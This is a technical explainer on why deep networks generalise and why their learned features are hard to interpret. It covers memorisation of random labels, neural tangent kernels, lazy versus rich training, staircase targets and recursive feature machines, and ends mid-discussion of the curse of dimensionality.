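# Representation learning: why deep networks generalise, and why their learned features are hard to read

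## What a learned representation is, and the two questions it raises

Representation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from examples how to describe its inputs, instead of using a description that people designed. Its best-known products are deep neural networks, which are used in today's image recognition, speech recognition and language models. Between the raw input and the answer, each network computes a series of intermediate descriptions that no engineer chose. Researchers ask whether these descriptions explain why deep networks give good answers on inputs outside their training data. They also ask why people struggle to read the descriptions, even though they can inspect every number in them.

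### Layers, and what each one hands on

The simplest deep network is a feedforward network, a chain of functions called layers. A network with three layers computes f(x) = f3(f2(f1(x))), where x is the input as a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image. Each layer takes the list produced by the layer before it, computes several weighted sums of its entries, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, relu(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer is usually little more than a linear readout, meaning a weighted sum of its inputs, or one such sum per category for classification.

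A representation is the list of numbers that a layer computes from an input and passes to the next layer. Each number is an activation, and the unit that computes it is a neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes in those numbers, such as the presence of a vertical edge. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the layer's activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of them. This direction may or may not coincide with a single neuron. The literature uses these terms more loosely. For example, *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012), a review that did much to define the field, uses "representation" and "features" almost interchangeably.

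XOR ("exclusive or") has only four possible inputs, but it is enough to show what a representation can do. It takes two binary values, x1 and x2, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No linear readout of the raw inputs can compute it. For any function f = a + b·x1 + c·x2, the values at (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sum as the values at (0,1) and (1,0), which is 2a + b + c. To compute XOR, f would have to be below some threshold at the first two points and above it at the other two, and then the sums could not be equal. The linear model with the smallest squared error outputs 0.5 for every input.

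One hidden layer (a layer between input and output) with two units solves this problem. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, gives a solution in which the two units compute h1 = relu(x1 + x2) and h2 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1), and the output is h1 − 2·h2.

| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 − 2·h2 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
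| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The readout is still linear, but the hidden layer has moved the points. In the input space, the four cases sit at the corners of a square, with the two classes on opposite diagonals. In the hidden layer, (0,1) and (1,0) both map to (1, 0), and the other two cases map to (0, 0) and (2, 1). The line h1 − 2·h2 = 0.5 now separates the classes. The relu is essential because without it the output would be 2 − x1 − x2, again a linear function of the inputs.

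### Features made by hand and features learned

The weights in the textbook's example were chosen by hand, but in practice gradient descent finds them. Training starts from small random weights and a set of labelled examples, and an error function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. For each weight, gradient descent computes how the error would change if the weight grew slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Backpropagation computes these rates of change for every layer by applying the chain rule of calculus, starting at the output layer and working back. Stochastic gradient descent repeats the step many thousands of times, using a few examples each time.

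Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong on examples from the same source that were not used in training. Generalisation is the network's performance on these unused examples, and the generalisation gap is the difference between the two errors. The XOR example has no gap to measure because its four cases are the whole task.

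The labels specify the final output but not what the hidden layers should compute, and this is where deep learning departs from older practice. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review for *Nature*, recall that for decades engineers had to build a feature extractor by hand before a classifier could do anything useful with an image or a recording. Their example is the Samoyed, a white dog that looks much like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and settings may differ in almost every pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds may hardly differ at all. A linear readout of pixels cannot group the Samoyeds together and separate them from the wolf. That takes features that respond to the small differences between dog and wolf and ignore the large ones between poses.

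Kernel methods avoid both designing features by hand and learning them. A kernel method makes predictions for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs, using a similarity measure (the kernel) that the designer fixes in advance. This is equivalent to a linear readout on a fixed, possibly infinite, set of features, and training adjusts only the readout. (A network whose weights barely move during training behaves the same way, with a kernel called the neural tangent kernel.) Under the popular Gaussian kernel, two images are similar when their pixel values are close. Bengio and colleagues object that a learner with such a kernel only interpolates between neighbouring examples, so it needs data for every rise and dip of the function it is learning. The number of rises and dips may grow exponentially with the number of interacting factors behind the data.

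The claim that learned features do better goes back at least to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. They trained a five-layer network on two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. Each fact was a triple, such as (Colin, aunt, Jennifer), and the network had to supply the third term from the first two. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked anyone's nationality or generation. After training, one of the six hidden units that received the person's name separated English from Italian, another encoded the generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The network trained on 100 of the 104 triples and got the other four right. Rumelhart and colleagues attributed this to the hidden features capturing the underlying structure of the task.

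Four test cases are very few, and the paper does not compare its network with one that could not form such features. The later reviews draw on more evidence and make a broader argument. Bengio and colleagues hypothesise that a good representation disentangles the factors that produced the data, such as the lighting, shape and material of an object in a photograph. Because each learned feature serves many inputs, whatever the network learns about one factor carries over to other inputs that share it. They cite two 2011 competitions on transfer between tasks, both won by representation-learning methods. LeCun and colleagues quantify the advantage by noting that n binary features allow 2^n combinations, and that a network can generalise to combinations absent from its training data. They add the condition that the process generating the data must itself be built up from components. Neither review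 establishes whether the features cause the good performance or merely accompany it.

### Networks that could have memorised

A learner with more adjustable weights than examples can in principle memorise the examples, and memorising them gives no reason to expect it to do well on new ones. Classical learning theory makes this worry precise. It bounds the generalisation gap by the capacity of the set of functions the learner can choose from, which is roughly how flexibly that set can fit arbitrary labels (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*). Deep networks have a very large number of weights, but gradient descent might reach only a small, well-behaved subset of the functions they can express. Their effective capacity would then be low, and the theory would still apply.

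Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) refuted this reply with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Then they replaced the training labels with random ones and trained again, without changing the networks or the optimiser settings. Because random labels bear no relation to the images, they expected training to fail or slow down badly. Instead, the networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training took longer only by a small constant factor.

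| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

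Guessing scores 10% on this task, and all four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. These figures come from runs without regularisers, the usual methods for reducing overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights. Adding two regularisers raised the Inception network's test accuracy on the true labels from 85.75% to 89.05%, so most of its accuracy did not depend on them. The result also held on the larger ImageNet dataset, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. A bigger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels there. With true labels and no regularisers, the same design scored 59.80% on test images, where guessing scores 0.1%.

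The number of parameters cannot explain these results. The small Inception network has 1.65 million weights in both runs, about 33 for every training image. The gap between its training and test accuracy is about 14 points with true labels and about 90 with random labels. Any quantity that depends only on the architecture is the same in both runs, so it cannot explain the difference. A bound on the gap that covers both runs must allow for 90 points, so it guarantees nothing useful about the run with true labels.

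Memorising also takes far fewer weights than these networks have. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. The construction uses d weights to project the examples onto a line and n relu thresholds, one just before each example, so that each example switches on exactly one more unit than the example before it. The n output weights can then be solved for one at a time along the line. For CIFAR-10 as they cropped it, with 50,000 images of 2,352 numbers, this comes to 102,352 weights, under a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table. Even a model with few parameters can have infinite capacity, such as the family of curves sin(αx) cited by Sterkenburg and colleagues, which has only one parameter.

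The experiment does not overturn the classical theorems. A guarantee that holds for every possible source of data requires low capacity, but a learner without that guarantee may still do well on the data it actually gets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, draws the narrower conclusion that bounds based on architecture alone are usually too weak. An informative account must also consider something such as the size of the trained weights, the geometry of the data or the bias of the training algorithm. Very many settings of the weights fit the training set perfectly, and the open question is why training on real labels arrives at one that also works on new images. Candidate answers include learned features that match the structure of the task and a built-in preference for simple functions.

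Results from Zhang and colleagues make the appeal to learned features less straightforward than the early reviews suggest. On CIFAR-10, a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels had a test error of 46%. When they first passed the images through a convolutional network with 32,000 random, untrained filters, the error fell to 17%, and to 15% with a regulariser. The small Inception network, which learned its features, had an error of about 14% under comparable conditions. People had chosen the convolutional form, which applies the same filters at every position in the image, but the random filters were not learned.

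The other finding, from *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), is that networks trained first on random labels and then on new images with real labels sometimes did better than networks trained only on the real labels. Under other conditions they did worse, because their later layers had specialised. So a network can learn a somewhat useful representation from the images alone, even while it memorises random labels and its test accuracy stays at chance.

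### Weights in plain view

Opacity here means that experts cannot say, on inspection, why a network gives the output it does. Nothing in the network is hidden from them. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient in a training run, which is more than most sciences can measure of their objects. They conclude that the obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, but they use "opacity" to mean lack of access. They agree that no unified scientific account explains why or how trained networks perform as they do.

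A very small network shows the difference. Poole and Mackworth's textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* takes the rule "if x then y else z" for three true-or-false inputs and first solves it by hand with two hidden units. One is on only when x and y are both true, the other only when x is false and z is true, and the output is high if either is on. Gradient descent on the same architecture produced this instead:

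h1 = relu(2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74)

h2 = relu(3.62x + 4.01y + 0.228z − 3.84)

output = sigmoid(−4.42h1 + 6.64h2 + 4.95)

Sigmoid is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The trained network is right to within 1% in every case, and all eleven of its parameters are on the page, yet few readers could say at a glance what it does. The constant 4.95 puts the output close to 1 by default. The unit h1 pushes the output down except when x is false and z is true, and h2 cancels that push when x and y are both true. The hand-made version worked differently, with two separate grounds for answering yes. Another training run can produce quite different weights, and Poole and Mackworth think networks of realistic size have too many parameters for anyone even to attempt such a reading. Rumelhart and colleagues had the same trouble in 1986, so they shrank every weight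 in the family-tree network by 0.2% after each update to make the useless ones fade and the rest easier to interpret.

Sterkenburg and colleagues distinguish two kinds of opacity, named here with terms from Søgaard, a philosopher of AI. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how its training data led to its weights. The arithmetic above settles the inference question for the eleven-parameter network, but it doesn't explain why this training run ended in veto and override when another might not.

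Training-opacity is closely related to the puzzle of the random labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues observe that understanding a training process includes explaining why it yields models that generalise, but they do not argue that understanding a trained network requires first explaining its generalisation. Zhang and colleagues were more hopeful, and expected a satisfying account of what separates networks that generalise from those that do not to help make networks interpretable too. That does not follow directly for inference-opacity, because a theory might explain why training on true labels produces features that work on new images and still leave an expert unable to name the features in any particular network.

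## The case that networks generalise because they learn features

Rumelhart and colleagues did not compare their family-tree network with one that couldn't change its representations. A fair comparison would give both networks the same architecture, starting weights and training data. If the network with fixed representations did worse on new data, then changing the representations helped the other network generalise. Theorists have worked out this comparison in detail for small networks and artificial tasks, where they know in advance which features would help. Their results make the strongest case that deep networks generalise because they learn features.

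### A network with its features frozen

The output of a network, f(x; θ), depends on the input x and on the list θ of all its weights. Near the starting weights θ0, a first-order expansion gives

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + ∇f(x; θ0) · (θ − θ0)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ0) has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the output for x changes with that weight. The entries may depend on x in a complicated way, but they are evaluated at the starting weights, so training does not change them. They act as fixed features, and θ − θ0 acts as a linear readout.

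One step of gradient descent on the squared error ½Σ(f(xi) − yi)², with step size η, changes the weights by −η Σ (f(xi) − yi) ∇f(xi; θ0), where the sum runs over the training examples. Putting this change into the expansion shows how the output moves for any input x, including one outside the training set:

change in f(x) = −η Σ K(x, xi) (f(xi) − yi), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ0) · ∇f(x′; θ0)

The function K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Two inputs are similar under K when the same small changes to the weights would move both outputs together. The error on each training example changes the prediction for x in proportion to that example's similarity to x, as in a kernel method.

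The expansion is only an approximation for an ordinary network, because the gradients change as the weights move. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) showed that it becomes exact for fully connected networks with a smooth nonlinearity as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide. They proved that in this limit K converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights, and that it stays constant throughout training. The labels don't affect K, so the network measures similarity the same way whether it is learning to tell dogs from wolves or day from night.

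### Why very wide networks stop learning features

A network can fit its data while its hidden layers barely change. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, explain this with a calculation for a network with one hidden layer of n units. The output is a weighted sum of n activations, and the starting weights have random signs, so the sum grows like √n. To keep the output at a normal size, each output weight must be about 1/√n. The gradient that reaches a hidden unit is proportional to its output weight, so one training step also changes each activation by about 1/√n.

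With 10,000 hidden units, each activation changes by about 0.01 from a typical size of 1. The output sums these 10,000 changes, each multiplied by an output weight of about 0.01. Each unit moved in the direction set by its own output weight, so the products all have the same sign and add up to about 1. The output therefore changes substantially even though the representation barely moves. As the number of hidden units n grows, the change in each activation goes to zero.

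Making the output weights smaller removes the problem. If they are about 1/n, and the step size for the hidden weights grows in proportion to n, each activation moves by about 1. The output adds up 10,000 of these changes, each multiplied by a weight of 0.0001, so it again moves by about 1. Several groups had studied this "mean-field" scaling for networks with one hidden layer. Yang and Hu extended it to deep networks and called it the maximal update parametrisation, or μP.

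They also proved that, at infinite width, any rule in a broad family of scaling rules that keeps training stable and lets the output change leads either to representations that change substantially or to a fixed kernel, never to both. The theorem assumes a tanh or smoothed relu nonlinearity and a training time that does not grow with width. The default scaling leads to a fixed kernel, because it stays stable only if the step size shrinks in inverse proportion to the width.

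The two limits differ most when a network trains on one task and then reuses its features for another. In the kernel limit, training on the first task doesn't help with the second, because it leaves the last hidden layer unchanged. Yang and Hu tested this with Word2Vec, a method that learns a list of numbers for each word from the words that appear near it in text. The lists for large US cities and for US states were essentially random in the kernel limit, whereas the feature-learning limit separated cities from states. The infinitely wide feature-learning network also did better than both the kernel versions and networks of finite width on word analogies and on recognising handwritten characters from a few examples. The finite networks came closer to it as they grew wider.

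Real networks do learn features under the default scaling. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) suggests that this is because their width is finite and their step sizes are larger than the infinite-width analysis permits. Some practical training may still be close to the kernel limit. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on a narrower task, changes it almost as the first-order expansion predicts.

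### Lazy and rich training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, found a way to freeze a network's features that is more direct than increasing its width and works at any width. They take a model whose output starts at zero and multiply that output by a constant α. When α is large, the weights need to move only slightly to produce the required output, so the gradients barely change. They prove that, for a fixed training time, the distance the weights travel shrinks in proportion to 1/α, as does the gap between the model's output and its first-order expansion. They named this regime lazy training. The opposite regime, in which the representations change substantially, is now usually called the rich regime.

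The size of the starting weights has the same effect. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no bias terms, doubling every weight multiplies the output by four, so large starting weights lead to lazy training, provided the initial output stays small. Experimenters can therefore move a network between rich and lazy training by rescaling its starting weights, without changing the architecture.

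Chizat and colleagues varied the size of the starting weights in a teacher-student experiment. The teacher is a network with three hidden relu units and random weights, and it labels the data. The student, a network of the same form with more hidden units, learns from these labels. The right features are known exactly because they are the weight directions of the teacher's three units. In a version with two-dimensional inputs, 15 training points and 20 student units, the researchers could plot the path of each unit's weights. The student's units turned and grew until they lay along the teacher's directions when the starting weights were small, but hardly moved when the starting weights were large. Both students reached almost zero training error.

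Simon and colleagues reran this experiment with 200 hidden units and varied only the multiplier on the output. With a multiplier of 0.1, the student's weights clustered around the teacher's directions, while at 30 they barely moved even though the training error fell.

The effect on new data appears in the larger version of the experiment, which used 100-dimensional inputs, 1,000 training points and 50 student units. Test error rose with the size of the starting weights, then levelled off at exactly the error of the linearised network. To check that overfitting late in training did not cause this, Chizat and colleagues also recorded the lowest test error at any point during training. In another run, they varied the student's width, n. Wider students had higher test error when the output scale shrank as 1/√n, but test error stayed near zero when it shrank as 1/n.

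This is close to the ideal comparison, but it has a complication. The authors also trained 50-unit students on an unlimited stream of fresh examples, where overfitting is impossible, and the lazy ones still ended with a higher error. So part of the deficit is that 50 frozen units cannot express the teacher's function at all, however much data they get. The experiment shows that movable features help, but it does not separate a better fit from better generalisation. The task also suits the student perfectly, because a few directions account for everything in the labels. (The same authors found that convolutional networks also lose accuracy on real photographs when they train lazily.)

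### What the first gradient step finds

None of this explains how gradient descent finds useful features, but for one class of tasks the explanation is short. Suppose the input x has d independent coordinates, each from a standard normal distribution, and the label is y = g(u·x), where u is a hidden direction of length 1 and g is a function with average value zero. The network has one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ aj σ(wj·x). Its output starts at zero, and its weight vectors wj start in random directions with length about 1.

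Because the initial output is zero, the initial error on each example is −y. If the output weights aj stay fixed, one gradient step on the average squared error moves each weight vector by

2η aj E[y σ′(wj·x) x]

where E is the average over inputs and σ′ is the slope of the nonlinearity. For normally distributed inputs, integration by parts gives E[F(x) x] = E[∇F(x)] for any well-behaved function F. Applied here, it splits the average into a part along u and a part along wj:

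E[y σ′(wj·x) x] = E[g′(u·x) σ′(wj·x)] u + E[g(u·x) σ″(wj·x)] wj

In many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to u, with an overlap of about 1/√d. The quantities u·x and wj·x are then almost independent, and each average of a product is close to the product of the averages. The coefficient of wj becomes the average of g times the average of σ″, which is zero because g averages to zero. What remains is

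change in wj ≈ 2η aj · E[σ′(z)] · E[g′(z)] · u, for z a standard normal variable

Every weight vector moves towards u or −u, depending on the sign of aj. Both directions are useful because the readout can supply the right sign later. The factor E[g′(z)] equals E[z g(z)], the slope of the best straight-line fit to g. If that slope is zero, this leading term vanishes, so the fast route requires the target to have a linear component along u.

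In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) made the argument rigorous for finite data, in a setting where the number of examples n, the input dimension d and the number of hidden units all grow in proportion. They proved that the first update to the whole weight matrix is close to rank one, meaning that its columns are all nearly multiples of a single vector. That vector is the average of yi·xi over the training set, which estimates the target's linear part. The estimate has sampling noise of length about √(d/n), so n must be of order d before u stands out from the noise.

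They then compared the new features with the old ones by fitting a separate readout to each with ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. In this setting, no such fit on the starting features can beat the best linear function of the raw inputs. The same limit holds for the network's NTK and for a large class of kernels that depend only on lengths and angles. One gradient step of modest size always lowers the error, but not below that limit. A larger step, growing with the square root of the number of hidden units, can reduce it below the limit for certain targets. Han and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying Optimization and Generalization of Deep Learning via Feature Learning Theory*, give the example where both the nonlinearity and g are tanh.

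The size of the gradient step matters because a modest step leaves each weight near its starting value, so the network still behaves almost linearly. Ba and colleagues assume normally distributed inputs with no preferred direction, a small initial output, and separate batches of data for the gradient step and the readout. They also train the layers one after the other, whereas ordinary training updates them together.

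*Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) studies targets with no useful linear part. Its algorithm subtracts the constant and linear parts of the labels before training, so it must rely on the next term in the expansion. For a single hidden direction u, that term is proportional to E[g″(z)] · (u·wj) · u. It still points along u, but the small overlap u·wj makes it weaker by a factor of about √d. Detecting it takes about d² examples instead of d.

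With r hidden directions, the corresponding condition is that the target curves, on average, along each of them. (Formally, its average matrix of second derivatives has rank r.) For a polynomial of degree p that meets this condition, Damian and colleagues prove that about d²r + dr^p examples are enough. Fixed kernels, including the NTK, need about d^p. For a fourth-degree polynomial of two hidden directions in 100 dimensions, ignoring constants, these come to 21,600 and 100 million examples.

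A small experiment shows the difference. The target depends on one hidden direction, u, in d = 10 dimensions, and half its variance comes from a quadratic term and half from a fourth-degree term. With enough data, the feature-learning network went from useless predictions to almost perfect ones in a single drop in error. Random features and the NTK learned only the quadratic half, as the theory predicts for anything between d² = 100 and d⁴ = 10,000 examples. The network needed the quadratic term only to find u. After that, it had to fit a function of one variable, which any method can do.

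The learned direction also carried over to a new task. Damian and colleagues trained the first layer on one function of u·x, then trained only the readout on another, a pure cubic. After training on about d² examples of the first function, a number of cubic examples that does not grow with d was enough for a useful prediction. With little or no training on the first function, it took about d³ cubic examples. This is a simple case of the transfer between tasks that Bengio and colleagues cited.

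### Staircase functions

Binary inputs make it easier to see what a target must offer before gradient descent can find its features. Let the input have 100 coordinates, each +1 or −1 at random, and let the label be

y = x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3

The learner starts with no information about which three coordinates matter. Such functions are called staircases because each term adds one new coordinate to the previous term.

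A fixed kernel cannot exploit this structure. Whatever the labels are, its prediction is a weighted sum of n functions K(x, xi), one for each training input. There are 161,700 ways to choose three coordinates out of 100, and the resulting products are all uncorrelated. If we add up the fraction of each product's variance that n functions can capture, the total is at most n. Averaged over all choices of the three coordinates, the kernel therefore misses at least a fraction 1 − n/161,700 of the last term's variance. To capture half of it on average, the kernel needs at least 80,850 examples. With d coordinates, the number needed is of order d³, and the two easier terms do not reduce it.

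A network that can change its features learns the staircase one term at a time. For a hidden unit whose weights start near zero, the gradient step for the weight on coordinate i is proportional to the average of y·xi·σ′(w·x). At first w·x is close to zero, so the slope σ′ is constant and the step is proportional to the average of y·xi, which is 1 for x1 and 0 for the other 99 coordinates. As the weight on x1 grows, the slope starts to vary with x1. The step for x2 then includes a term proportional to the average of y·x1·x2, which is also 1, so the weight on x2 starts to grow. With a suitable nonlinearity, the slope now contains a part proportional to x1x2, so the weight on x3 grows in the same way. At each stage the signal is of order 1 and the sampling noise has total length about √(d/n), so on the order of d examples are enough.

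Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz formalised this picture in a theorem in 2022. According to Damian and colleagues, they studied binary inputs under the mean-field scaling and identified the condition a target must meet for the network to learn it from a number of examples linear in d. They call this condition the merged-staircase property. Roughly, a target has the property if its terms can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new coordinate.

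Without its first two terms, the target is y = x1x2x3. The average of y·xi is then zero for every coordinate, and so is the average of y·xi·xj for every pair, so a unit whose weights start at exactly zero gets no signal about which coordinates matter. With random starting weights of about 1/√d = 0.1, the unit's slope contains a small term proportional to w2w3·x2x3, which gives a signal of about 0.01 on x1. The sampling noise on a single coordinate is about 1/√n, so the signal rises above this noise at around n = d² = 10,000. That figure assumes the learner can pick out the few largest entries of the gradient. In a plain gradient step, the noise on all 100 coordinates counts, and the same reasoning gives d³.

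| Target, with d = 100 | Fixed kernel | Feature-learning network |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 | d³ = 1,000,000 | d = 100 |
| x1x2x3 | d³ = 1,000,000 | d² to d³ = 10,000 to 1,000,000 |

The entries are orders of magnitude with all constants dropped, and the last one comes from the rough count above, not from a theorem, but the pattern does not depend on these details. Both targets involve the same three coordinates and the same product, so their ideal features are identical. Without the lower steps, the network's advantage shrinks from a factor of 10,000 to 100 at best, and may disappear.

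The starting weights also matter. XOR, written with +1 and −1, is the product x1x2 (up to sign), so it lacks the first step of the staircase. Damian and colleagues note that two-layer networks can still learn a noisy version of it from a number of examples linear in d, and they attribute the stricter condition to the assumption that the hidden weights start at zero. For products of more variables, their lower bound is consistent with the count above. Some polynomials of degree p depend on a single direction but have no lower-degree part to reveal it, and a heuristic version of the bound suggests that gradient descent needs at least about d^(p/2) examples to learn them.

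### Feature learning in a kernel method

If learned features are what counts, giving them to a kernel method should close much of the gap. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did this in 2024 with a quantity called the average gradient outer product. For a predictor f, take its gradient with respect to the input (not the weights), multiply that vector by its own transpose to form a d × d matrix, and average over the training inputs:

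G = average of ∇f(xi) ∇f(xi)ᵀ

The diagonal entries of the matrix G measure how strongly the prediction depends on each input coordinate, and the full matrix does so for every direction. If f(x) = g(u·x), the gradient is g′(u·x)·u, so G is a multiple of uuᵀ and is zero in every direction perpendicular to u.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that, across several architectures, the average gradient outer product taken with respect to a layer's input closely tracks what that layer's trained weights pick out. If W is the layer's weight matrix, then WᵀW is roughly proportional to a power of that outer product. Simon and colleagues list this relation, the neural feature ansatz, among the simple empirical laws on which a theory of deep learning could build.

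The recursive feature machine uses the same matrix without any network. It first fits the training data with an ordinary kernel based on the distance between inputs. It then computes G from the fitted function and replaces the squared distance ‖x − x′‖² with (x − x′)ᵀG(x − x′). This gives more weight to directions that mattered to the first fit and less to the others. The machine fits the data again with the new kernel and repeats the cycle a few times.

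The target from Damian and colleagues' experiment shows why this can work. With between 100 and 10,000 examples, a fixed kernel learns only the quadratic half, (z² − 1)/2 with z = u·x. The derivative of that function is z, and the average of z² is 1, so G = uuᵀ. In the next round, the distance between two inputs is the difference between their positions along u. The kernel could not learn the fourth-degree term in ten dimensions, but that term is now a function of one variable. Real data would make the first fit noisy and G only approximately right, but the process is the same as in the network, where learning an easy part of the target reveals the direction needed to learn the rest. On x1x2x3 with too few examples, the first fit would capture almost none of the product, so G would have no useful direction to amplify.

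Recursive feature machines learned task-specific features that fixed kernels miss, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported that these machines matched or outperformed neural networks on tabular data. This supports the claim that features matter, since a kernel method improves when its similarity measure adapts to the task instead of staying fixed. It also counts against the stronger claim that only deep networks, or only backpropagation, can produce such features.

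In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) question whether networks go beyond kernel methods. They extend a formula that Domingos published in 2020 to the optimisers in common use. The formula follows from the NTK calculation if the gradients are evaluated at the current weights instead of the starting ones. The change in a trained model's output for x is then a sum over training examples, each weighted by its error and its similarity to x, accumulated over training. Guo and colleagues use this view to challenge the idea that deep learning discovers new representations, and describe gradient descent as selecting features from a space that the architecture fixes in advance.

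The formula is correct, but it does not weaken the comparisons above, because the lower bounds for kernel methods apply only to kernels fixed before training, and this kernel changes during training in response to the labels. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the kernel develops a structure that reflects the classes. Whether to call that process selection or discovery is largely a matter of wording, since either way the network's similarity measure adapts to the task, which a lazy network's does not.

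### What the data must supply

The theorems so far mostly assume inputs with no structure of their own, so everything a network learns about u comes from the labels. Real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) study how this affects networks with many layers but no nonlinearity. The target is also linear, with noise of variance σ². The inputs have variance 1 + γ in one direction, called the spike, and variance 1 in the others. The parameter ρ measures how well the spike lines up with the target.

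They calculate how one gradient step changes the similarity between training inputs in each layer. In every layer, the similarity gains one component aligned with the labels. The component's strength is proportional to ℓ(ℓ+1)(2ℓ+1)/6 for layer ℓ, so it is 14 times as strong in the third layer as in the first. Ridge regression on the new features gives the same predictor as on the old ones, multiplied by a constant of at least 1. Ridge regression shrinks predictions towards zero to suppress noise, and the learned features partly undo this shrinkage, which reduces the systematic error but amplifies the noise.

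The trade is worth making only for some data. Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that no amount of this feature learning beats a well-tuned ridge regression on the original features if the inputs vary equally in all directions or the spike is unrelated to the target. They also prove that it beats ridge regression when ρ²/σ², a signal-to-noise ratio, lies within a certain range. With one training example for every five input dimensions and a spike of strength γ = 10, their formula gives a range of about 0.13 to 0.48. With a weak spike of γ = 0.25, the ratio would have to exceed 5.5.

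This does not contradict Ba and colleagues, who found an advantage for inputs with no preferred direction, because the two results concern different gains. In their setting the target is a curve, and learning the direction u lets the network fit the curved part that a fixed kernel misses. A linear target has no curved part, so the only possible gain for a linear network is a better balance between shrinkage and noise, which depends on the inputs.

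A network may also learn features that are present in the training set but useless elsewhere. Han and Huang review work in which every input has two parts: a fixed signal vector multiplied by the label, and a patch of random noise. A small convolutional network can reach low training error by growing its weights along the signal or along the noise patches of individual examples. Cao and colleagues showed in 2022 that the outcome depends on the number of examples and the relative strength of the signal. Above a threshold, the test error is close to zero, but below it the network memorises the noise and the test error stays above a fixed level, even though the training error is just as low.

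The optimiser can also affect whether the network generalises. In a version of this model with sparse noise, Zou and colleagues proved in 2023 that plain gradient descent reaches a solution that generalises, while Adam, a popular method that rescales the step for each weight, can reach one that does no better than chance on new data. Both networks fit the training data and change their representations substantially, so the rich regime does not guarantee good features.

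Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, try to predict when learning succeeds without solving each case separately. They treat a trained network as a random draw from the networks that fit the data reasonably well, favouring those with small weights. They then ask how likely a network with random weights is to match the target. The number of examples needed is at least proportional to the negative logarithm of that probability. If the probability is e^−1000, the network needs at least on the order of 1,000 examples, up to factors that depend on the noise level.

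The rare random networks that match the target tend to have internal structure that resembles learned features, because that is the least improbable way to match it. In some, a few neurons specialise in one feature, and in others a whole layer aligns slightly with it. Rubin and colleagues estimate how improbable each pattern is and predict that the least improbable one will appear. Their method reproduces several known scaling laws and gives new predictions for three-layer networks and for attention heads, a component of language models. It relies on heuristic steps and a simplified picture of training. Their case for features is also compatible with a rival account, since the targets that random networks match more often are those the architecture already favours before training.

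## How successive layers refine a representation

Most target functions in the theorems on feature learning depend on a few directions or coordinates of the input, and a network with one hidden layer can learn them. The theorems therefore give a reason to let features change during training, but little reason to stack many layers. The usual argument for depth is that images and sentences consist of parts, which consist of smaller parts, and each layer could recover one level of this structure from the level below. Depth would then help explain how networks learn from a realistic number of examples.

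### The curse of dimensionality

A learning method that relies only on nearby inputs tending to have similar outputs needs a training example close to every new input. In a space of d dimensions, the typical distance between neighbouring examples shrinks in proportion to P^(−1/d) as their number P grows. Halving this distance takes 2^d times as many examples, or 4 times as many in two dimensions and about 10^15 in fifty. This exponential growth with dimension is called the curse of dimensionality.

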